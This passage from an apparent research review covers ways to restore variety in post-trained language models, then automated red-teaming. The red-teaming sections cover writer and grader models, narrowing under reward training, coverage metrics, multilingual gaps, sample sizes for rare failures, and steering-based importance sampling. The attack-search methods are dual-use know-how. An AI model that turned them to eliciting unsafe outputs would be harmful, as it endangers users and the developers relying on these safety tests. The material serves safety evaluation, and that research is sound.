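4. The most common answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.

If café names score between 2 and 10 and each group covers a quarter of that range, any name scoring at least 8 can be the preferred example. An unusual name scoring 8.5 would then be chosen over "The Daily Grind", which scores 10. Wider groups allow rarer answers but also weaker ones.

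Lanchantin and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and a job. They generated 10,000 people with each model, then divided the numbers of different names, cities and jobs by the number of valid answers. The three results averaged 24% for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after DivPO, using the versions of both methods that generate new training pairs during training. The reward model scored DivPO's answers slightly higher than DPO's. However, they trained and tested the models on the same prompt, so the result doesn't show that DivPO makes models more varied in general.

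The second task used different story titles for training and testing. The model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. DivPO's lists contained 75% more distinct words than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. When the original Llama model turned the lists into full paragraphs, the gain shrank to 15%, with quality 2.3% lower. The diversity figures count distinct words, so they are weak evidence about whether the plots differed.

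### Keeping the base model's choice of subject

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to write helpful answers, but also to prefer the subjects in its examples. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to separate what an answer is about from how well the model writes it. The method starts during pre-training, when another model labels each passage with tags such as "LOCATION: Baghdad". The new model learns to write the tags before the passage, so it learns how subjects vary across its whole training text.

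During SFT, each example contains a prompt, tags and an answer. The model is trained on the answer but on almost none of the tags, so its distribution over tags stays close to the one it learned in pre-training. When someone asks for a story, the model samples some tags and writes a story to match.

Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and measured how evenly their stories were spread over features such as location, genre and the main character's name. The largest model scored 8.56 before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 after SFT with tags, so the tags prevented about 85% of the loss. They prevented only 56% for the 1-billion-parameter model.

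The method had little effect on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The largest model averaged 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without, and its GSM8K score was one point higher with tags. But these models are much smaller than commercial assistants, and they had only supervised fine-tuning, so later preference tuning might still narrow their answers. The method also worked much less well on a model that hadn't seen tags during pre-training, so it isn't an easy fix for an existing assistant.

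### Training numbered roles to differ

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that can start from an existing assistant. One model answers the same prompt under six instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The role numbers mean nothing at first. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer for its distance in meaning from the most similar of the other five. Because the reward uses the nearest answer, five near-copies can't earn a high reward just because the sixth is unusual.

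An answer earns this reward only if its quality passes a threshold, which depends on five answers to the same prompt from the original model:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score),

where α is a chosen fraction. If the original answers score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 5. An answer can therefore earn the diversity reward while scoring below the original average of 6. A separate reward for quality works against this, and there are penalties for excessive length and for switching languages.

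At the end of training, a user can send the prompt under several role numbers to get varied answers, or leave the role out to get an ordinary one. This table compares versions of Qwen3-8B, with the average distance taken from open-ended chat prompts:

| Model | Average distance in meaning | Quality on NoveltyBench | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without reasoning | 0.132 | 4.58 | 84.5% |
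| DivPO, without reasoning | 0.274 | 4.87 | 80.5% |
| MoDA, without reasoning | 0.482 | 5.47 | 86.7% |
| Original, with reasoning | 0.136 | 4.90 | 90.3% |
| DivPO, with reasoning | 0.200 | 5.06 | 84.9% |
| MoDA, with reasoning | 0.909 | 3.39 | 83.9% |

Without written reasoning, MoDA was better on all three measures. Its average over seven tests of general ability also rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. But it made little difference to variety when the model proposed future research papers, and quality fell slightly on both scientific tasks.

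The results with reasoning are less convincing. An average distance of 0.909 means the answers had almost nothing in common, although answers to the same question should at least share a subject. The fall in quality on NoveltyBench suggests that some of the extra variety came from worse answers. For the chat prompts, the paper reports general test accuracy, measured without the roles, instead of a quality score, so we can't tell how good the varied answers were.

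One of the paper's examples shows both the benefit and the risk. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles were variations on the same kind of title: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

### Can the variety come back without retraining?

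Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while a finished model is in use. Their main evidence is that stopping Think from writing out its reasoning didn't make its answers more varied on most tasks. This evidence covers only one change, and they didn't try personas, constraints or lists.

Evidence from brainstorming contradicts the general form of the claim. Adding personas to the prompt was enough to close most of the gap in diversity between GPT-4o's product ideas and students' ideas. Although the model rarely gave these ideas in response to a plain prompt, it could still produce them after post-training.

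*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from recent commercial models. In its method, the model first lists the decisions that will shape an answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It then lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. The model lists options for the next decision in light of that choice, and so on until it has a plan to write from. Choosing ancient Rome as the setting, for example, may lead to plots about gladiators that wouldn't appear in a general list. Five decisions with ten options each allow 100,000 plans, even if the model always lists the same options in the same situation.

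When Claude Opus 4.8 gave 256 answers to each open-ended chat prompt, this method made its diversity score 7.1 times as high as direct prompting did. Geng and colleagues counted only answers that scored above 95% of the average quality from direct prompting, so poor answers can't explain the gain. Diversity also rose as models got better at following instructions, whereas with other methods it often stayed level or fell.

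The second-best method was asking for a list. It took 256 answers from lists to match the variety of about 55 from Gacha Decoding. But each Gacha answer takes several steps. If one answer involves five decisions and takes eight calls to the model, 55 answers take 440 calls, while 256 answers in lists of ten take 26. Lists may therefore still need less computation for the same variety.

Springer and colleagues' results support a weaker version of the claim. They tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and neither lists nor brainstorming before writing made the assistants' stories as varied as the base models'. They didn't test personas or random choices between options. The brainstorming studies compared assistants with people, not base models, so they don't show how much of the variety lost in training came back. They do show that someone who needs varied ideas can often get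 them without retraining the model.

### What a commercial model's customers can use

Most of the options in this section require access that customers of a commercial model don't have. They can't switch to its base model or an earlier checkpoint unless the provider offers one. BACo and conformative decoding also need a matching base model. Only whoever trains the model from the start can tag the pre-training text. MoDA needs reinforcement learning with a custom reward that compares several answers at once.

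DivPO is the most realistic training method for customers whose provider lets them fine-tune the model on their own pairs of preferred and rejected answers. One version measures rarity by how often words appear in the answers, so it doesn't need the model's token probabilities. The customer would still need a way to score quality and should check that the tuned model remains reliable on other tasks.

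Customers can also use a small open model to generate ideas and the commercial model to write them up, as Lanchantin and colleagues did when they passed DivPO's word lists to an unmodified Llama model. The full paragraphs gained less variety than the word lists, which suggests that the second model may remove some of it. Lists, personas and Gacha Decoding need only ordinary access to a model. MoDA's numbered roles can also be typed into any prompt, but they worked much less well without the training. The MoDA-trained model's answers were 77% further apart than those from the untrained model given the same roles.

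## Does it narrow the safety tests that models write?

Training a model to write tests that succeed tends to make the tests more alike. It is less clear how much an assistant's ordinary tendency to give similar answers adds to this. Narrow tests can make a system look safer than it is because they may miss its weakest point.

Red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a system behave badly, so that developers can fix the faults. Writing these inputs by hand is slow and expensive, so developers now have language models write many of them. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, described the basic procedure:

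1. A writer model generates test inputs, such as questions that could open a conversation.
2. The system under test answers each one.
3. A grader, which can be a classifier, a program or another language model, marks the answers that count as failures.

An AI agent that can send emails or move money needs more elaborate tests. In He, Mitra and colleagues' *ASPIRE* (2026), the writer model first chooses a harmful outcome to look for, where the agent will encounter misleading content, and the general approach. A second step turns this plan into a full scenario with an ordinary user request.

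Suppose the travel company wants to test its new chatbot this way. The tests could be narrow because the writer model keeps producing the most typical ones, such as rude messages, or because the company rewards the model for every failure it causes, so the model learns to repeat whatever worked. The company's list of risks may also be too short and omit, for example, an impostor who changes someone else's booking. Drawing more samples can partly offset the model's tendency to write typical tests, and a better reward can discourage repetition, but neither adds a missing risk to the list.

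### Rewarding success

Perez and colleagues' experiment is an early example of a search that repeats what worked. They used Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, to write test questions for a chatbot built from the same model. Given a simple prompt, Gopher wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Gopher for questions that drew such replies. The share that did so rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

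Gopher had not been through preference tuning, so preference tuning can't explain the repetition. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model made a large difference. With a somewhat stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as likely to cause offensive replies as those written by paid human testers.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety during training. A 14-billion-parameter writer produced eight tests for each of 26 harmful requests, before training and after each of 24 updates. This table compares the start and end of three runs. Variety is the average cosine distance between tests for the same request, as a percentage of its value before training:

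| Run | Variety retained | First-try success before training | First-try success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 4% | 73% |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 62% | 0% | 81% |

In two of the runs, variety first rose to 141% and 166% of its starting value, so an early check would have suggested that training had made the tests more varied. The later fall was partly due to the tests getting longer. Among tests of similar length, the models kept 67–72% of their starting variety.

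A follow-up experiment looked for the cause. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, had the writer produce 16 tests at a time for one request. Each test earned 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training then used the score

(reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

If four of the 16 tests succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes get the same score whether they use four different approaches or one. If none of the 16 succeeds, every score is 0, so a request that never causes a failure provides no training signal for the writer.

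The successful tests were less varied than the full set at every update, including the first. New tests that resembled an earlier success were 10–15 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others. Combined with a reward that ignores variety, these differences would push the model writing the tests towards a few patterns.

The narrowing does not seem to come from the system under test learning to resist all but a few kinds of test, because variety fell sooner when that system stayed fixed. After 12 updates, the writer kept 50% of its variety against a fixed system and 89% against one that was also learning. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. Training the system under test therefore seemed to delay the narrowing without preventing it. The reward is the most likely cause, but this is not proven, because each condition had only one run and Tava did not try a different reward.

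By the last four updates, 83–88% of the tests in the main run began with the same four words. The overlap in three-word phrases between whole tests had hardly changed, so a count of phrases would not have shown the change.

Models that write more successful tests don't always write less varied ones. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the more successful trained models tended to write more diverse tests, although the successful tests from an untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained models.

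### The writer's own habits

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the test-writing model's habitual answers. An experiment that did would give the same instructions to a base model and its post-trained version, without any reward for success, and compare all the tests they wrote, including those that failed.

He and colleagues come closest to answering this, because they ran the same search with four different writer models. The general approaches in the successful tests were about equally varied for all four, but the variety of harmful outcomes differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.90 with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.59 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which He and colleagues call mode collapse. But they counted only tests that succeeded, so the smaller model may instead have thought of just as many outcomes and lacked the skill to bring about the harder ones.

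Across the three runs in Tava, 19 of the untrained writers' 20 successful tests used one of just two broad approaches, out of the seven that Tava distinguished. This could reflect the writers' habits, but it could equally mean that the other five approaches rarely worked on the system being tested.

Still, the kind of assistant that repeats product ideas and metaphors will probably repeat test ideas too. Perez and colleagues warn that a biased model is too unlikely to write about some topics, which is partly why they generated hundreds of thousands of tests. If a topic has a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming up in each test, it will almost certainly come up at least once in 500,000 tests, but has only a 1% chance of doing so in 1,000.

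### How narrow tests flatter a system

Someone looking for a fault needs only one kind of test that works, so a system's safety depends on its weakest area. Here is an invented set of results for the travel company's chatbot, which the company tested on only two of five risks:

| Risk | Tested? | True share of cases handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive replies | Yes | 97% |
| Revealing another customer's details | Yes | 94% |
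| Promising refunds that don't exist | No | 96% |
| Unsafe health advice | No | 88% |
| Changing a booking for an impostor | No | 61% |

The company would report a worst result of 94%, while the true worst result is 61%. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, state the general rule. If S is the set of classes tested, C is the set of all classes, and R is the share of cases a system handles safely in a class, then

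lowest R in S ≥ lowest R in C.

Testing another class can lower the worst result but never raise it. It can raise the average, since the new class could be easier than those already tested. The rule about the worst result applies to true rates, not to estimates from a few tests, where one class can come out lowest by bad luck.

If the company picked two of the five risks at random, it would have a 40% chance of including the weakest one, and the worst result it reported would average 79%, well above 61%. A model that writes the most typical tests might do worse than a random choice, because developers have probably already fixed the most obvious faults.

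A search that includes a class of approach can still miss weaknesses if it hardly explores that class. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an automated tester, free to try anything, failed to break the model in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the tester had to use one particular class of approach, it failed in only 36%. The unrestricted search had therefore made the model look much safer than it was.

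Narrow tests can also make safety training less effective, because developers often train a system on the tests it failed. In another experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, researchers expanded a system's training data with tests that mostly followed two templates. The system's failure rate on an unfamiliar family of tests rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Measuring coverage

A success rate doesn't show how many different faults a search has found. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring outputs one at a time can't reveal mode collapse either. Measuring coverage requires sorting the tests or failures into categories and looking at the whole set.

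He and colleagues use normalised entropy, which measures how evenly the items are spread over K categories. If category k has a share pₖ of the items, the score is

− Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K.

The score is 0 if every item falls in one category and 1 if all the categories have equal shares. Suppose the travel company finds 100 failures, split equally between two of its five risk categories. The score is ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43. If it instead finds 80 failures in one category and five in each of the other four, the score is 0.48. The company should also report the number of categories in which it found failures, because the two scores are close even though the first search found failures in two categories and the second in all five.

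Normalised entropy doesn't account for categories that nobody listed. If the company's list had contained only the two risks where it found failures, the same 100 failures would have received a perfect score of 1 (ln 2 / ln 2) instead of a poor one.

The score can also miss narrowing inside a category. In one of Tava's runs, the writer's tests became more evenly spread across the broad approaches during training. But the average distance between tests that used the same approach for the same request fell from 0.21 to 0.13.

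Entropy calculated from failures alone depends on the system being tested as well as the tests. A chatbot with a single fault would produce an entropy of 0 even if the tests covered every risk equally. Calculating entropy for all the tests as well as for the failures would show whether the tests were narrow or the fault was confined to one area.

*STELLAR* (2026) groups failures by similarity instead of using a fixed list, then measures the share of these clusters that each testing method reaches. The clusters can include kinds of failure nobody anticipated, but not failures that no method found.

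### Designing wider tests

The most direct remedy is a coverage target. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, searched for six kinds of failure in the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The full version of their search had to find failures in most of the categories and keep the tests varied. They then removed each requirement in turn:

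| Version of the search | Failures found | Categories reached | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both requirements | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No coverage target | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |

Without the coverage target, the search found almost as many failures and scored almost as high for diversity, but it missed four of the six categories. The normalised entropy of its failures could have been at most 0.39, compared with 0.98 for the full version. The numbers are small and come from the team that designed the method, but they show why a diversity score can't replace checking which risks the tests reached.

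Developers can also reward the test-writing model for tests that differ from its earlier ones, but it is hard to define "different" so that a new wording doesn't count as a new kind of test. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by OpenAI researchers, describes a model that did well on the usual diversity measures but often learned only a small set of tactics. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports the same problem in more recent methods, whose models could satisfy a diversity reward by rewording a few strategies. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google now rewards its automated tester for new kinds of approach rather than new wordings.

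Diversity rewards can also disrupt training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that adding one sometimes improved both the success and variety of the tests, but some runs collapsed and produced models that wrote very poor tests.

Splitting the work is another option. He and colleagues gave one part of their system the job of looking for new kinds of failure and another the job of following up on promising ones:

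| Version | Tests that succeeded | Different failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Following up only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Looking for new kinds only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who compared the single-task versions only by success rate would have chosen the one that found less than a third as many different failures.

Showing the model its previous tests takes fewer resources and helps for the same reason that asking for a list does. In *SIRAJ* (2025), this change raised the average number of different action sequences that the tests produced in an agent from 18.3 to 28.4.

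Using several writer models should help if their tests have different gaps. But models from different companies often use the same metaphors and product phrases, so a developer should check how much the models' tests overlap before relying on a second model. He et al. tested their four writers separately and did not report what the writers would have found in combination.

### Are human testers still needed?

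Automated testers have found more failures than people in direct comparisons. With the same number of queries, Wei and colleagues' method found 47 failures and three human experts found 12. The experts found nothing in one of the six categories. Other studies report the same pattern on standard benchmarks, with automated testers also working faster and more cheaply. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces an automated tester of that name, argues that existing red-teaming methods don't scale and have become a bottleneck.

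The technical paper on *GPT-Red* (2026) calls GPT-Red a state-of-the-art red-teaming model and compares it with human testers on one set of agent scenarios, but notes that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general. The paper also reports strong diversity in GPT-Red's tests, a judgment based on reading examples. Damianakis and Psounis note that GPT-Red had collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single system.

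Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that these comparisons show less than they seem to. A benchmark measures how well a tester searches a list of harms that developers wrote beforehand, and most such lists are in English and reflect the laws and institutions of a few countries. Automation can search the list more thoroughly without revealing harms missing from it. Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which manufacturers calibrated mostly on people with light skin. The devices missed dangerously low blood oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

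To test the argument, Gaikwad gave an open Llama model 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages were unsafe, and an English-only test would have missed them. Of those 35, 24 were answers to the 25 requests that included extra context.

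The experiment is small, and the translated requests aren't independent, because each one appears in five languages. A small Llama model graded the answers, and no speaker of the languages checked its grades. The results show that English tests can miss failures in other languages, but not how common those failures are.

These studies are weaker evidence that only people can find the gap. The harmful requests were the same in every language, and software translated them, ran the tests and graded the results. People widened the tests by deciding to add languages, and automation then found the failures. Gaikwad argues that people familiar with other languages and places are more likely to notice what is missing, but accepts that the argument would fail if automated testers limited to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people did. None of these studies made that comparison.

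Gaikwad therefore recommends measuring separately how efficiently a tester searches a list of harms and how quickly new kinds are added to it. For the travel company, a model could write thousands of tests for the five known risks, while staff who handle complaints in different countries look for a sixth. Perez and colleagues' results also suggest that people and models write different kinds of tests. Of the human testers' questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's, so a larger share of the model's questions checked whether innocent-looking messages could cause trouble.

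### When the grader misses the same faults

A wider set of tests helps only if the grader detects the failures. The model that writes the tests and the model that grades the answers are often related. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, both came from the Gopher family, as did the chatbot being tested, although the grader was also trained on conversations that people had labelled. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* suggests using capable models to generate goals for the tests, judge whether the tests succeeded and assess their diversity. If such a model doesn't detect a particular harm, it could leave that harm out of the tests and also miss it in the answers.

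Suppose the travel company's chatbot has 100 faults, the writer's tests expose 70 of them, and the grader can recognise 70. The company finds about 49 faults if the writer's and grader's gaps are unrelated, and all 70 that the tests expose if the gaps are identical. If the company then improves the writer so that its tests expose all 100, it finds about 21 more faults when the gaps are unrelated but none when they are identical. In the identical case, it may wrongly conclude that it has found every fault.

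Training can also pass the grader's errors on to the writer. If the grader marks a harmful answer as safe, the test that caused it earns no reward, and the writer learns to produce fewer tests of that kind. If the grader marks safe answers as failures, the writer learns to produce more tests that cause this error. Tava could not rule out grader errors as part of the reason some patterns succeeded more often, because a single classifier judged all the tests and no person checked its judgments.

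Perez and colleagues list bias in the writer and the grader as limits of their method, but didn't measure how much these biases overlap. A grader from another model family may have different gaps from the writer's. For some tests, a program can check the outcome directly. A study by He and colleagues counted a failure only if fixed rules confirmed that the harmful action had happened, and used a language model to help interpret unclear cases.

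Where no program can decide whether an answer is safe, people can check a sample of the grader's decisions. The sample should include answers that the grader marked as safe, since those contain the failures it missed. If 0.5% of the answers marked safe are really failures, a random sample of 200 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. The reviewers also need to recognise the harm, so a Yoruba speaker should check the answers in Yoruba.

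## Can uniform answers hide rare failures?

A model that almost always gives its usual answer may fail less often, which is a real gain in safety. But a small test is then less likely to catch the failures that remain. Suppose the travel company's chatbot sometimes promises a refund that doesn't exist when a customer asks to cancel. This table compares a test of 100 independent runs of that question with a million real uses:

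| Chance of failure per answer | Chance that 100 runs all miss it | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 100 |

If the failure rate p falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, 9,000 fewer customers in a million receive a false promise. But the company's 100-run test now misses the failure about 90% of the time, because the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ and 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. The company would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

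### What a clean test rules out

A clean test still limits how high the failure rate is likely to be. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 clean runs, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%, which allows up to about 30,000 failures in a million uses. It would need about three million clean runs to lower that bound to 1 in a million.

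The shortcut overstates the bound for very small tests. After five clean runs, it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%, which is still high. The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, that the grader catches every failure, and that customers use the chatbot under the same conditions as the test.

### Testing at the wrong temperature

Temperature is one of those conditions. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which gives three possible answers with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, has a harmful 1% answer. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts that answer's probability to about 1 in 8,200. A test of 100 runs has a 63% chance of finding it at temperature 1 and a 1.2% chance at 0.5.

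If the chatbot also runs at a temperature of 0.5, its customers get the lower rate of harmful answers too. If the company tests at 0.5 but runs the chatbot at 1, the test makes it look about 80 times safer than it is. Lower temperatures can also make a system worse. If the harmful answer were the one given 90% of the time, its share would rise to 99%.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often changing the temperature or random seed changes the result of a safety test. (A seed is a number that fixes the software's random choices.) Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. For 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

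When only the seed varied, the label changed for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, averaged over the models. Not all of these changes reflect a change in safety. Counting partial help as either a refusal or full help reduced the overall figure from 24.9% to between 11% and 18%. The grader also sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. Labels were least stable for copyright requests, where it is less clear what counts as harm, and hardly changed for self-harm requests.

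Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0 and several at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. This advice suits someone who wants to know what a model usually does, but it doesn't help much with rare failures. If a model refuses 19 times out of 20, the majority label is "refusal", so a single refusal counts as correct.

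Verdicts can become more changeable without failures becoming more common. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that the average failure rate on 100 harmful prompts was mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the failure rates of individual prompts became much more spread out. Suppose five of 100 prompts always fail at temperature 0 and the rest never do, while at a higher temperature all 100 fail 5% of the time. The average is 5% in both cases, but running each prompt 20 times would reveal failures on five prompts at temperature 0 and about 64 at the higher temperature.

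Uniform answers don't always hide failures. If a model always gives the same answer to a given prompt, running each prompt once is enough to find every prompt that causes a failure. Failures are harder to find when a model nearly always refuses a request but occasionally complies.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also found that average failure rates stayed fairly stable between temperatures 0 and 0.8 for three of four models. For the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from about 8% to 3% as the temperature rose. Most of this fall must have come from fewer gibberish answers, because the study counted gibberish as a failure and it made up 6.1% of the model's answers at temperature 0.

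Some tests seem to give more consistent overall results than others when repeated. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) ran a benchmark five times on the same model at temperature 0.7, and the results varied enough that luck could change a researcher's conclusion. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents, ran 60 cases three times and found a fairly stable overall failure rate. The number of failures varied by at most one in 27 of its 30 categories, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds because the categories averaged only two cases each.

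### How many failures do single answers miss?

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, compared a single answer with a very large sample. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around refusals. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer, temperature 0 | 10,000 answers, temperature 1 |
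|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo 3, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 1 to 56. The comparison changes the temperature as well as the number of answers, so the increase doesn't come from repetition alone. Grader errors also accumulate. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 safe answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that some scoring procedures gave high scores to incoherent answers that didn't help with the request. People should therefore check the flagged answers before a developer acts on a rare failure.

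Generating 10,000 answers to every request takes too much computation for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They used activation steering, described earlier, to create an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and sampled from that version. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose that 50 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and that each is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/1,000, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 50 × 1/1,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

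These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it but most outside testers of commercial models can't.

### New prompts or more repeats?

Testing one prompt a million times would still tell a tester little about how the model answers a slightly different prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

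Suppose that 1% of the ways to ask about a cancellation make the travel chatbot fail half the time, while the rest never do. The company can run 1,000 tests. If it tests ten random wordings 100 times each, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten can cause the failure. If it tests 1,000 random wordings once each, the chance of seeing no failure is below 1%.

New prompts also give a better estimate of the average failure rate. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a formula for a different kind of estimate, but the same reasoning applies here. With T runs in total and M runs per prompt, the variance of the estimated average is

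(M × V₁ + V₂) / T,

where V₁ measures how much failure rates differ between prompts and V₂ measures how much results differ between runs of the same prompt. Repeating prompts increases M, which makes the estimate less precise unless every prompt has the same failure rate. In the cancellation example, the true average is 0.5%. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points with 1,000 wordings and 1.6 with ten.

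The formula assumes that new prompts are free and unlimited. When they run out, rewording the existing prompts may be the next best use of the money. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached this conclusion for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its method used all the available questions before varying the prompts, which roughly halved the error. MMLU isn't a safety test, so the best way to split the money could be different for harmful requests.

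Some repeated runs are useful for checking how precise an estimate is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that calculates the margin of error from disagreement between runs of the same task. On a programming benchmark, it gave narrower margins than random sampling at the same cost for 15 of 16 model configurations. Uniform answers help because the margin shrinks when repeated runs agree.

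Repeats matter more to a developer who wants to know which prompts can ever cause a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts five times each, then 150 times each in a separate test:

| Model | Unsafe answers, 5 runs | Unsafe answers, 150 runs | Prompts that failed, 5 runs | Prompts that failed, 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
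| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

Five runs were enough to estimate the average, but they missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and nearly three quarters of Gemma's. Some of the missed failures may be grading errors, since the grader agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of 200 sampled answers.

To avoid running every prompt 150 times, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the first five runs to predict which of the prompts that hadn't yet failed were most likely to fail later. The top tenth of its ranking contained 25% of the failures still hidden in Qwen and 19% of those in Gemma, compared with an expected 10% for a random tenth. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed worked almost as well.

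For Qwen, running every prompt five times and the top tenth another 150 times would take about 102,000 runs, or 12% of the number needed to run every prompt 150 times. This would identify 972 of the 1,561 prompts that failed in either test. The same number of runs would also be enough to run every prompt 18 times, and a comparison with random selection doesn't show which plan finds more failures.

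It makes sense for the travel company to spend most of the budget on different questions and wordings that cover all its known risks. It could then repeat the questions that resemble known failures and any where a single failure would do serious damage.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A developer can't test a billion prompts before releasing a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the riskiest prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test:

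1. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability p that the model's answer would show the unwanted behaviour.
2. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that scored at least as high.
4. They extended the line to a share of 1 in n, which gives a forecast of the highest probability among n prompts.

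Under this method, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is 1 in 10⁶ among 100 prompts and 1 in 10⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will fail about once in 460 answers, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. The developer could therefore predict a serious risk even though no test answer had shown the behaviour.

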